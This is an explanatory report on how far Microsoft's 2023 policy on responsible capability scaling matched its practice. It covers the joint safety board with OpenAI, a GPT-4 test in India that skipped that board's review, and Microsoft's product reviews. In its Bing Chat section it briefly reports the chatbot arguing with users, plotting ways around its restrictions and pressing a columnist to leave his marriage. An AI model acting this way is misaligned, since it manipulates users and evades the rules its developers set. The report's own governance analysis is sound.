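# Microsoft's 2023 policy on responsible capability scaling and how far its practice matched it

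## What the UK government asked for and what Microsoft answered

Responsible capability scaling is the UK government's 2023 name for a way of managing risk as AI models grow more capable. A developer decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, which safeguards each level requires, and when it would stop. Microsoft described its own approach in October 2023 in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*. The company relied on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for its most advanced models and offered them to customers through its cloud service, Azure, and in products such as Bing Chat. The governance it described is therefore partly shared. A joint board with OpenAI reviews new models, Microsoft reviews the products it builds on them, and a council of senior leaders handles the hard questions.

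### The summit and the request

Microsoft wrote the document for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit dealt with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. In September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. The UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six that did: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK Government's web page collecting the answers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also lists a seventh company, Inflection.

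The government asked about nine areas. The first was responsible capability scaling, and the second was model evaluations and red teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm). The others were sharing information on models, securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), handling reports of vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material, researching AI's risks, preventing misuse, and controlling training data.

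On 27 October the government also published a companion paper under the same title, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK Government, 2023), with detailed practices for each area. It described the paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, told readers not to treat it as mandatory policy, and acknowledged that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. An archived copy of Microsoft's answer (Microsoft, 2023) is dated 26 October, the day before the paper came out. A company that left out a practice therefore broke no rule or promise, but the paper is still useful for assessing what its answer contained.

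### The seven practices

The UK Government listed seven practices for capability scaling. A developer should assess a model's risks before building it and again before releasing it, then keep monitoring them afterwards. The early assessment matters because a dangerous model can do harm if it is stolen or leaked, even if the developer never releases it.

The developer should also set risk thresholds in advance. The government's example was a company that resolves not to deploy a system that significantly raises the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, and it suggested lower buffer thresholds to keep a fast-improving model from overshooting. For each threshold, the developer should commit to particular mitigations, such as refusal training, content filters or restricted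 access, and assess the risk that remains once they are in place. If a model reaches a threshold without the agreed mitigations, the developer should be ready to pause training or cut back access, and should warn customers in advance that this could happen.

These practices depend on one another. Each mitigation has to be tied to a threshold, and nobody can tell when a pause is due unless the mitigation has been agreed in advance.

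The remaining practices concern how a company applies and enforces the scheme. The company should fit mitigations to each stage of a model's life, from internal use through public access to the irreversible release of its weights. It should tell governments when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment. It should also hold named people inside the company accountable and give outsiders some way to verify that it follows its own policy.

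### Microsoft's claims

Microsoft gave capability scaling a little over a page. Almost all of it describes things the company said it was already doing.

Microsoft's answer began with models. Microsoft collaborated with OpenAI as OpenAI developed new frontier models on Azure supercomputers, and it referred readers to OpenAI's own answer for details of the Risk-Informed Development Policy, which was still in progress. (The archived copy has "Responsible Development Policy" instead.) The two companies had together defined capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model must be reviewed before its first release or a later deployment. The joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), whose processes date from 2021, conducts the review, which includes finding out what the model can do. Microsoft reported that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. Staff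 prepare detailed records for the board of how they identified, measured and managed the risks, drawing on adversarial testing and third-party evaluations "as appropriate".

Microsoft said that after the joint review it evaluates the model again on its own, as part of a product, where it can add further mitigations and measure their effect. Its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chair a Responsible AI Council of senior leaders. Designated staff in each product group work with a central Office of Responsible AI. Lessons from this work feed into policies on guardrails and on "off-limits technology development", though Microsoft did not name anything that was off limits.

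Microsoft made few promises in its section on capability scaling. It declared itself committed to responsible development and deployment, which is too general to test, and said it expected the DSB process "to evolve over time", which commits it to nothing. It made a firmer commitment in the next section, on red teaming, where it said it was building up the capacity to have independent experts test for dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, before the release of new, highly capable foundation models that it might train itself. The section on capability scaling has no equivalent commitment. Microsoft's one policy position there was support for an international system of licences for frontier models.

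The table sets these claims against the government's practices.

| UK government's practice | Microsoft's nearest claim in the section | Kind of claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk before development and deployment, and monitor | Joint review before release; separate review of products | Existing practice | A stated assessment before training starts |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Capability thresholds that trigger a review | Existing practice | The thresholds themselves, and any limit on risk |
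| Commit to mitigations at each threshold | A check for "effective and appropriate mitigations" before a product's release | Existing practice | Any mitigation tied to a threshold |
| Fit mitigations to each stage | Guardrails across release stages and deployment contexts; extra mitigations in products | Existing practice | Which guardrails apply at which stage |
| Prepare to pause | None; the closest is the mention of "off-limits" development | Existing practice | Any condition for pausing, or plan for doing so |
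| Share risk assessments with governments | Information flows between licence holders and regulators | Policy position | Any present arrangement with a government |
| Internal accountability and external verification | The Council and responsible staff; third-party evaluations "as appropriate" | Existing practice | Outside checks that Microsoft follows the policy |

Microsoft's answers match the government's requests most closely on stages of deployment and internal accountability. The table slightly understates Microsoft's response on sharing, which Microsoft addressed in a separate answer describing exchanges with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

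The most important gap concerns thresholds, a word Microsoft and the government used for different things. If a new model proved far better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, the developer under the government's scheme would already have stated how much added risk of cyberattack it would tolerate and which safeguards it required, and it would hold the model back until they were in place. Under Microsoft's description, the new ability would send the model to the DSB, which would decide what to do. Microsoft did not specify what finding would oblige the board to refuse or what safeguard it would have to demand, so a model could cross every threshold, pass review and be released without breaching anything in the section.

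Nor did Microsoft publish the thresholds, so an outsider could not tell whether a given model had crossed one, and hence whether the companies had skipped a review that they owed. (Microsoft published capability thresholds of its own only in February 2025.)

The looser design has some merit, because a board with discretion can weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well as test results. The government advised developers to do this, and acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk. But Microsoft described no fixed minimum, and setting one would still have left the board discretion above it.

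Microsoft's own choice of highlights is further evidence of this. *Progress with our AI commitments*, the blog post that accompanied the document, listed five areas of progress, none of which concerned thresholds or the DSB: a stronger red team, tighter security procedures, labels on AI-generated images, research grants, and work with the Frontier Model Forum and similar groups.

### An outside score

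Academics including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist assessed the answers almost at once in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, a piece for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. They compared six companies' documents with 42 practices they drew from the government's paper. A team of 15 gave each company 2 points for each practice its documents met, 1 for each one they perhaps met and 0 for each one they failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score.

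Anthropic came first with 82%. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The reviewers thought Microsoft's security controls were excellent. Microsoft lost points mainly on capability scaling because, the reviewers wrote, it "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished policy. OpenAI also lost points on capability scaling, for not having published that policy. It had yet to make clear whether the policy would include thresholds during development, mitigations for each threshold, and preparations to pause. Of the six companies, only Anthropic had published a policy of this kind.

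"Simply refers" is too harsh a description of Microsoft's section, which also covers the DSB, the product review and the Council, but the underlying criticism is fair. Microsoft was silent or vague on the same practices that OpenAI had left open, so a reader who followed the reference to OpenAI would not have found the missing limits there either.

Microsoft's 75% is 63 points and OpenAI's 74% is 62, a difference of one "maybe" on one practice. The seven practices on capability scaling make up only a sixth of the 42. A company could have failed all seven and still scored 83%, so Microsoft's overall mark is weak evidence about this part of its policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review, posted the scoring sheet so that readers could try other scores, and invited criticism of the method. They scored what companies had written, so a company that described a review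 it never carried out would have earned the same points as one that carried it out every time.

### Microsoft's position on licensing

Microsoft went beyond the government's list of practices by supporting "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for the development and deployment of highly capable frontier models. Under this regime, regulators could oversee risks and mitigations and receive information from licence holders. It was the only proposal in this section of Microsoft's response that would have provided outside checks.

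The company had held the view since at least May 2023, when Smith called for a new US agency. Microsoft wanted licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). Smith also told a conference of the British trade body techUK that a powerful model would probably have to pass a safety review, "just like an aeroplane, a bus, and an automobile", and should probably need a licence, as City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* reported.

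Smith (2023) gave the fullest version in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He argued that the risks of frontier models were too important, and their scale too uncertain, for self-regulation alone, and he welcomed a licensing proposal from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He thought licensing should make developers meet defined safety objectives, which might involve testing before release and advance notice of large training runs. It should also keep regulators informed and let a system evaluated as safe in one country qualify as safe in another, as common standards do for aircraft. The proposal would have required a licence for Microsoft's own cloud business, because it runs AI data centres.

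Twenty months later Smith took a different position. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI on the European model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it would be disastrous, and Smith agreed. Smith said legislators had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements" because they would slow innovation (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). His written testimony, *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025), dealt with electricity, skills, research funding and exports, and did not mention licences for frontier models.

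Cruz phrased his question in a way that encouraged that answer, and at the same hearing Smith said yes when another senator asked whether the country needed its standards institute, NIST, to set AI standards. Still, a licence that a developer must obtain before deploying a model is a pre-approval requirement, so Smith's answer contradicts what he told the Senate in 2023.

Smith moved back toward his earlier position in 2026, after Washington had begun to intervene in model releases. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, that Smith thought the government was right to act and agreed that frontier models need assessment before release, but complained that officials lacked the proper tools. He still advised them not to be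 "heavy-handed". An executive order in June had created a voluntary review before release and expressly avoided formal licensing.

By October, Smith was calling voluntary pledges a good step that was no longer enough, in a BBC interview summarised in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). He proposed an emergency brake, which he had also urged on the Senate in 2023, for AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. He also proposed a legal duty to tell victims when AI agents break into their systems. He thought the biggest question was whether government evaluators should approve frontier models before release, and pointed out that milk and passenger aircraft already face inspection and certification.

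Microsoft's position on licensing was therefore not consistent. By October 2026 Smith was close to his 2023 view again, since government sign-off before release would in practice amount to a licence, although Constantin does not report him using that word. Microsoft broke no promise in between, because it had pledged only its support, but it withheld that support at a hearing where a senator asked Smith directly about prior approval.

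## Joint review with OpenAI through the Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft ran jointly with its own supplier, OpenAI, was the main check on new frontier models in the absence of government licensing. It is the closest the 2023 policy comes to requiring approval before release. Former OpenAI staff and directors have since described parts of the DSB's record to journalists and in court, so outsiders can compare some of it with Microsoft's claims.

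### How the review was meant to work

A model that crosses one of the joint thresholds needs a review before its first release or a "downstream deployment", which would include building an existing model into a search engine. Staff prepare a file for the board using terms from NIST. They map the risks by working out how the model could cause harm, measure them by testing how often it does, and manage them by adding safeguards and checking their effect. Microsoft said its teams combined its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI systems, with OpenAI's experience of releasing models.

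On a joint board, each company can spot risks that the other would miss, because OpenAI knows the model best and Microsoft knows the products. The drawback is that both companies earn money when a model ships.

Microsoft left out the rules that determine how much the board could do about a dangerous model. It did not say who the members are, how many come from each company, how the board votes, whether it can block a release that a chief executive wants, or what happens if one company goes ahead without the board. Press reports in 2024 and 2026 and coverage of a 2026 trial described particular cases but not the rules, and the joint thresholds also remain unpublished. Microsoft's description fits a board that only gives advice as well as one whose approval requires the consent of both companies, which would give each a veto over the other.

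### The Bing test in India

Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India well before the public launch in February 2023. By late November 2022, some of them were complaining about it on a Microsoft forum, according to Futurism's *Beta Busted*, and their complaints resembled those Western users made a few months later. Fortune (2023) also traced the chatbot's odd behaviour back to India. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That was probably true of 2020, but it did not make clear which model Indian users were talking to by the end of 2022.

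Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 New York Times report that some OpenAI employees believed the Bing test contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft started the test without the DSB's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the system out more widely.

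This was thin evidence at the time. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it was his only specific complaint in the article. Platformer suggested that he and other staff gave so little detail because their agreements with OpenAI forbade them to say more.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

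In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in The New Yorker. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage on India. An OpenAI employee stopped Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning that Microsoft had released a model there "without completing a required safety review". Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored". Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, contradicting the earlier denial, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

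Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, places the confirmation after The New Yorker's 2026 article, but it relies on other people's reporting and gives no date. The story therefore changed sometime in the roughly two years between Shaw's denial in June 2024 and the aftermath of the article.

The sources also differ on which model was involved. The New Yorker passage refers to "an early version of ChatGPT", while Madhyamam and Kokotajlo refer to GPT-4. GPT-4 is a model that later ran inside the ChatGPT product, so the magazine may have used the more familiar name. The evidence for GPT-4 is much stronger. Microsoft's reported confirmation names it, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026).

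It is less clear who at OpenAI knew beforehand. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, which would be worse than an oversight. In Kokotajlo's version, the safety board learned of the test from complaints about Bing, which suggests that nobody had asked the board. Both accounts can be true if the advice came from OpenAI staff who did not sit on the board.

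These accounts also don't establish that the board approved the Indian test afterwards. The approval Shaw mentioned was for the early 2023 release, and he mentioned it while denying that GPT-4 had been in India at all. Kokotajlo's complaint that the board failed to stop the wider rollout is consistent with the board approving the test later or making no decision.

Microsoft would have had to stretch the wording of the 2023 policy to argue that a limited trial is not a release, since putting a model in front of search users is a deployment in any ordinary sense. The rules that applied in 2022 might have been looser, but The New Yorker described the review as required. Shaw argued in 2024 that the trial had not used an OpenAI model, which turned out to be wrong. He did not argue that trials were exempt from review.

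Microsoft published its policy about a year after the test, so the test did not break the policy, but it does undercut two of the policy's claims. Microsoft wrote that it had "exercised" the review process on GPT-4, which is literally true if Shaw was right about the approval in early 2023. But a pre-release review is meant to happen before the public uses the model, and users in India used GPT-4 before the review. Microsoft presented GPT-4 as an example of the process working without mentioning that the company had bypassed the process in that test.

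The other claim is that the board's processes dated from 2021. If so, it is odd that a "predecessor" approved GPT-4 in early 2023. The companies may have begun some kind of joint review in 2021 and only later given it the name and form of the DSB. Microsoft's phrase, "the joint DSB's processes", could just about describe that. But Kokotajlo and Campbell both identified the DSB itself as the body that had not cleared the Indian test. Either the board existed in 2022 and Shaw's description was imprecise, or it did not yet exist and Microsoft's policy overstated how long it had been operating.

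Campbell told the court that the model itself had posed no huge risk, but that the lapse concerned her as a precedent, because the companies would need reliable habits by the time their models became more dangerous. That seems right. GPT-4 was a weak model by the standards of 2026, and the harm on record amounts to some unpleasant conversations. thezvi thinks the test had permanent effects, because the chatbot's persona, Sydney, ended up in the training data of later models. But the public launch in February 2023 produced far more writing about Sydney than the Indian trial did, so most of that effect would have happened anyway. A review process is worth having only if companies follow it even when they expect to pass, because the review is how they find out whether that expectation is correct.

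### Other disputed approvals

Besides the India case, The New Yorker reported that Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board with McCauley, had checked Altman's assurance that a set of GPT-4 features had safety approval and found that some did not. Toner and McCauley both voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but OpenAI reinstated him within days.

Their evidence came up again in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused them of betraying its mission as a charity. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Toner said the directors often learned of important developments at the company from Twitter, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This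 Week*.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific testimony. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reported that she asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and that his account did not match Altman's. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Big Technology identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, less than two weeks after Microsoft published its policy.

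Murati then made sure that the model went through the board anyway, according to Tokenfeed, an unsigned news digest. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, however, told the court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Schizer was not vouching for the claim, whereas Murati was there at the time. If Tokenfeed's report of her testimony is right, the review took place because she double-checked what Altman had told her.

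She probably meant the joint board, though the coverage does not settle it. Futurism calls it "an internal safety board" and Shopifreaks calls it OpenAI's own, which would make this a story about OpenAI alone, not Microsoft. But Big Technology and Shopifreaks both use the joint board's name. Shopifreaks also describes the DSB as OpenAI's when it reports Campbell's evidence on India, while the New York Times and Madhyamam both describe a joint body in that case. OpenAI's staff could easily have called a board they shared with Microsoft theirs.

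If the board involved was the joint one, the episode shows a practical problem with keeping the thresholds secret. Altman allegedly claimed that GPT-4 Turbo fell outside the review. This could have been true, because a cheaper version of an approved model might well not cross a new threshold. If the thresholds had been public, anyone could have checked. Instead, even OpenAI's chief technology officer went to the general counsel to find out.

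OpenAI's answers have been general. In 2024 its spokeswoman Lindsey Held told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but she did not address the Indian test. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported Altman's testimony that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to Tech Brew, his lawyers complained in a legal brief that Molo had used the cross-examination for "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Musk's claims failed because they were brought too late, so the verdict did not settle any question about safety, though a reporter discussing it on OPB, a US public broadcaster, expected OpenAI to present it as a judge's endorsement.

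### The policy that Microsoft deferred to

In December 2023 OpenAI finished the policy to which Microsoft had referred its readers, and published it as the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI undertook to score its frontier models on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that score was high or lower. On paper, this filled much of the gap that Microsoft had left, because the UK government had asked for limits of this kind and Microsoft's description of the DSB lacks them. From then on, an OpenAI model bound for Microsoft's customers had a published standard to meet, although OpenAI had written the standard and would assess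 its own models against it.

Part of Microsoft's policy relied on limits that OpenAI controlled and could change. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, and it allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

There is some evidence that OpenAI applied the framework under time pressure. Three people told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush through the new tests to meet the launch date for GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The company denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises a Financial Times report that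 by 2025 OpenAI was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the shorter testing period "reckless".

Shorter testing is not always worse, since evaluators can automate much of what they once did by hand, but the testers in these reports thought they had too little time. The DSB's file on any OpenAI model depends heavily on their work, so a hurried evaluation at OpenAI also weakens the joint review, even if the board reads the file carefully.

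### The partnership and the board since 2025

The DSB made sense in 2023 because Microsoft had so little frontier technology of its own. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. The relationship has since loosened. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm, and Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters. The accompanying agreement left Microsoft free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a person can) alone or with other partners. The companies revised their terms again in April 2026.

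As a joint board, the DSB can review only what Microsoft and OpenAI share. Even if it works exactly as Microsoft described, it will cover a smaller part of Microsoft's business if the company builds more for itself or buys more from other developers.

Microsoft and OpenAI have written precise rules on other subjects, including a veto. Microsoft's early investment deal let it block OpenAI from merging with anyone, according to the New Yorker extracts in thezvi. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, discovered the provision as the deal was closing and was appalled, because OpenAI had promised in its charter to join forces with a safer rival if one came close to general intelligence first. It is still unknown whether the companies ever wrote down a veto for the DSB.

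It is also unclear whether the DSB still meets. The latest substantial public discussion of it is the May 2026 testimony, in which witnesses described events of 2022 and 2023. In 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board of directors. That committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, now has the final decision on releasing OpenAI's new models, including the Astra model of September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. A joint review could still inform the committee's decision, but the DSB's approval would not be enough by itself to release an OpenAI model.

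OpenAI has also moved some of its controls to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes confining models to sealed-off environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely while OpenAI's own staff use them. As Microsoft described the DSB in 2023, it would have reviewed a model only when one of the companies was preparing to release or deploy it.

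## Microsoft's own review of products before release

Microsoft said in 2023 that it "independently" ran a further safety review when a model cleared by the DSB was built into a product, such as a search engine or an office assistant. "Independently" here means without OpenAI, since Microsoft's own staff do the review under the company's own rules.

Reviewing the product as well as the model is useful because a product adds things the bare model lacks, such as hidden instructions, content filters and access to the web or a user's email, which can make the model safer or more dangerous. But the second review depends on how much the reviewers know about the model. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that only a "select few teams inside Microsoft" could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder. Everyone else at Microsoft had to judge the models by how they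 behaved.

### The steps in the Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft (2022) released version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. It sets 17 goals under six headings: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness.

A product team starts with an impact assessment, usually while it is still deciding what the product is for. For each intended use, Microsoft asks the team to list on a template the people the system will affect and the benefits and harms to each of them. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team has to revisit it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

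The team also checks the system against two lists, Restricted Uses and Sensitive Uses. Restricted Uses have their own rules. Sensitive Uses go to the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that runs the programme, which can impose extra requirements. A use is sensitive if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how some face recognition cases go through this process. A Responsible AI Champ, an employee who advises colleagues on the rules, gathers the facts and looks for precedents. If there are none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics.

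The team then works through the goals that apply. For many of them it chooses a measure, sets "Responsible Release Criteria" (the results the system should reach), runs the tests and records the outcome. Under reliability, for example, it must define an acceptable error rate and work out how long it would take to roll the whole system back. Monitoring and repeat tests continue after release.

The weak point is that the rules for human oversight and reliability don't forbid releasing a system that misses its criteria, which the team wrote itself. If the system misses the human oversight criteria, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If it misses the reliability criteria, the team must reconsider the intended uses and update the documentation.

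The Standard also doesn't say how senior the reviewers must be. Each part of the company identifies its reviewers through its own compliance process, so a division can largely approve its own ordinary products. The Office of Responsible AI has clear authority only over Sensitive Uses, where it decides how to proceed if a system can't meet the criteria.

### Uses and capabilities

Microsoft designed the Standard to prevent harm from particular uses of AI. The blog post introducing it gave the example of systems that claim to infer people's emotions, which Microsoft had decided to analyse case by case (Microsoft, 2022). That approach suits a technology like face recognition, which is fairly harmless for sorting holiday photos but could lead police to jail the wrong person if they rely on it.

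Version 2 of the Standard requires teams to tell customers what a system can and can't do, but no level of capability triggers an extra test, approval or other requirement. If a team replaced a chatbot's model with a much stronger one and kept the same intended uses, it would not have to update the impact assessment until the next annual review or release stage. The Standard mentions red teaming only once, as a recommended way to look for stereotyping.

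A dangerous ability could still come up for review indirectly. Microsoft's definition of a Sensitive Use covers foreseeable misuse, so a model that could help someone build a weapon might count as a risk of physical injury. But someone would first have to discover the ability, and the Standard did not require anyone to look for it.

Microsoft filled part of this gap in 2023 with separate requirements for generative AI, outlined in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). Teams that use a ready-made model must study what is known about its capabilities and limitations. For high-risk applications, experts from outside the product team do the red teaming. Senior experts then review the results before launch and can require changes. This is probably the second review mentioned in the 2023 policy. When the reviewers find gaps, they "agree on further mitigations" with the product team and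 its leaders, but Microsoft did not explain who decides if they disagree.

### The Council and the staff below it

The Responsible AI Council ranks above the reviewers. In 2023 it brought together the executives accountable for responsible AI and people from research, engineering and policy. Each product group had a corporate vice president who answered for its compliance, a Division Lead who organised the work, and Champs who helped individual teams. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the policies and ran the Sensitive Uses reviews.

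This structure has barely changed. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Brad Smith and Kevin Scott still led the Council in 2026, which meets every quarter. Its members are now corporate vice presidents from across the business, including sales. The programme's leaders also report to a committee of Microsoft's board of directors. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme for abilities that formal policy may not cover yet, such as long-term memory and operating a computer. Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

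Microsoft's 2023 description of the Council was accurate and remains so, at least on paper. Microsoft has described the Council's members and timetable but not its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the Council has ever stopped a release.

### Bing Chat

Microsoft used Bing Chat as its example of the whole process in 2023. By Microsoft's account, it began by red teaming the model with OpenAI. A mixed team of experts then attacked the application over many rounds before a limited preview, while other testers looked for problems that ordinary use might cause. Engineers measured how often the chatbot produced harmful or unfounded content, and how often jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's rules, succeeded. They partly automated these measurements so they could repeat them whenever the product changed.

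To manage the risks, Microsoft released Bing Chat in stages, linked its answers to sources, filtered its output and gave the model standing instructions. It also limited the number of exchanges in a session to keep conversations from drifting.

After its launch in February 2023, the chatbot argued with users, plotted ways around its restrictions and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft quickly capped session length and the number of daily turns, and later relaxed the caps, according to Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*.

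Microsoft added the session limit listed in its 2023 policy because earlier conversations had gone badly. The list is accurate, since Microsoft did not claim that the limit was there from the start, but it leaves out those conversations.

The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources said OpenAI had told Microsoft that the model needed more training before it went into Bing, and had suggested going slower, according to HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready*. Microsoft declined to comment on "rumors or speculation" when TheWrap asked, according to *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. All four outlets that reported the warning were relaying the Journal's story, so they count as one piece of evidence. But the story is plausible, since users in the Indian test had complained about similar behaviour months earlier.

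This was a failure of the second layer in particular, because a review of the finished product ought to cover how people will use it, and people have long conversations with chatbots. Either the testers missed the problem or someone knew about it and launched anyway. If Microsoft's spokesman was right that a joint body had approved the release, both layers failed to stop it.

However, the episode does not show that Microsoft skipped the review. The staged release also helped, because Microsoft found the fault during a preview and could limit it quickly. Bing Chat launched too early to be a fair test of the generative AI requirements, which Microsoft was still working out or formalised later that year.

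### What Microsoft has reported since

Microsoft has kept its July 2023 promise to publish a yearly report on its responsible AI programme. It published reports in May 2024, in 2025 and in September 2026.

The number of reviews has grown quickly. Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). They submitted nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. The Sensitive Uses team received 300 cases in 2023 and more than 450 in the year to June 2026. Its running total rose from just over 900 in the first report to just over 1,900 in the third, so it received roughly 550 cases in the eighteen months between those two periods.

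These figures are evidence of a busy review process, but they cover only the number of submissions, not how many products the reviewers delayed, changed or refused.

Microsoft handles nearly 2,500 cases a year, or about ten every working day, and has automated some of the sorting. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and the system directs them to the requirements for its level of risk. This is sensible because most releases don't need a panel of experts, but a wrong answer could send a risky product to the requirements for a lower level of risk. Microsoft says it has added quality control to address this.

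The case studies show more clearly what a review can change. In 2024 Microsoft wanted to use the audio abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o to let people talk to its Copilot assistant. Internal and external red teams tested the model and the product, with and without extra safeguards. One risk was that Copilot might imitate a real person's voice, so the team built a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the available voices.

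In 2026 the Sensitive Uses team reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. The team building it added a rule that users must approve such actions unless they have already given permission. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited programme in March and more widely in June. Microsoft chose to publish successes like this one, so they don't show how its reviews usually turn out.

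### The 2026 Standard

Cowork qualified for review because of what it could do, namely act on its own. The version of the Standard that Microsoft introduced in 2026 makes room for this kind of reasoning. It has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. The first chapter treats three things separately:

- models
- platform services, which customers use to build and run their own AI systems
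- applications, such as Copilot

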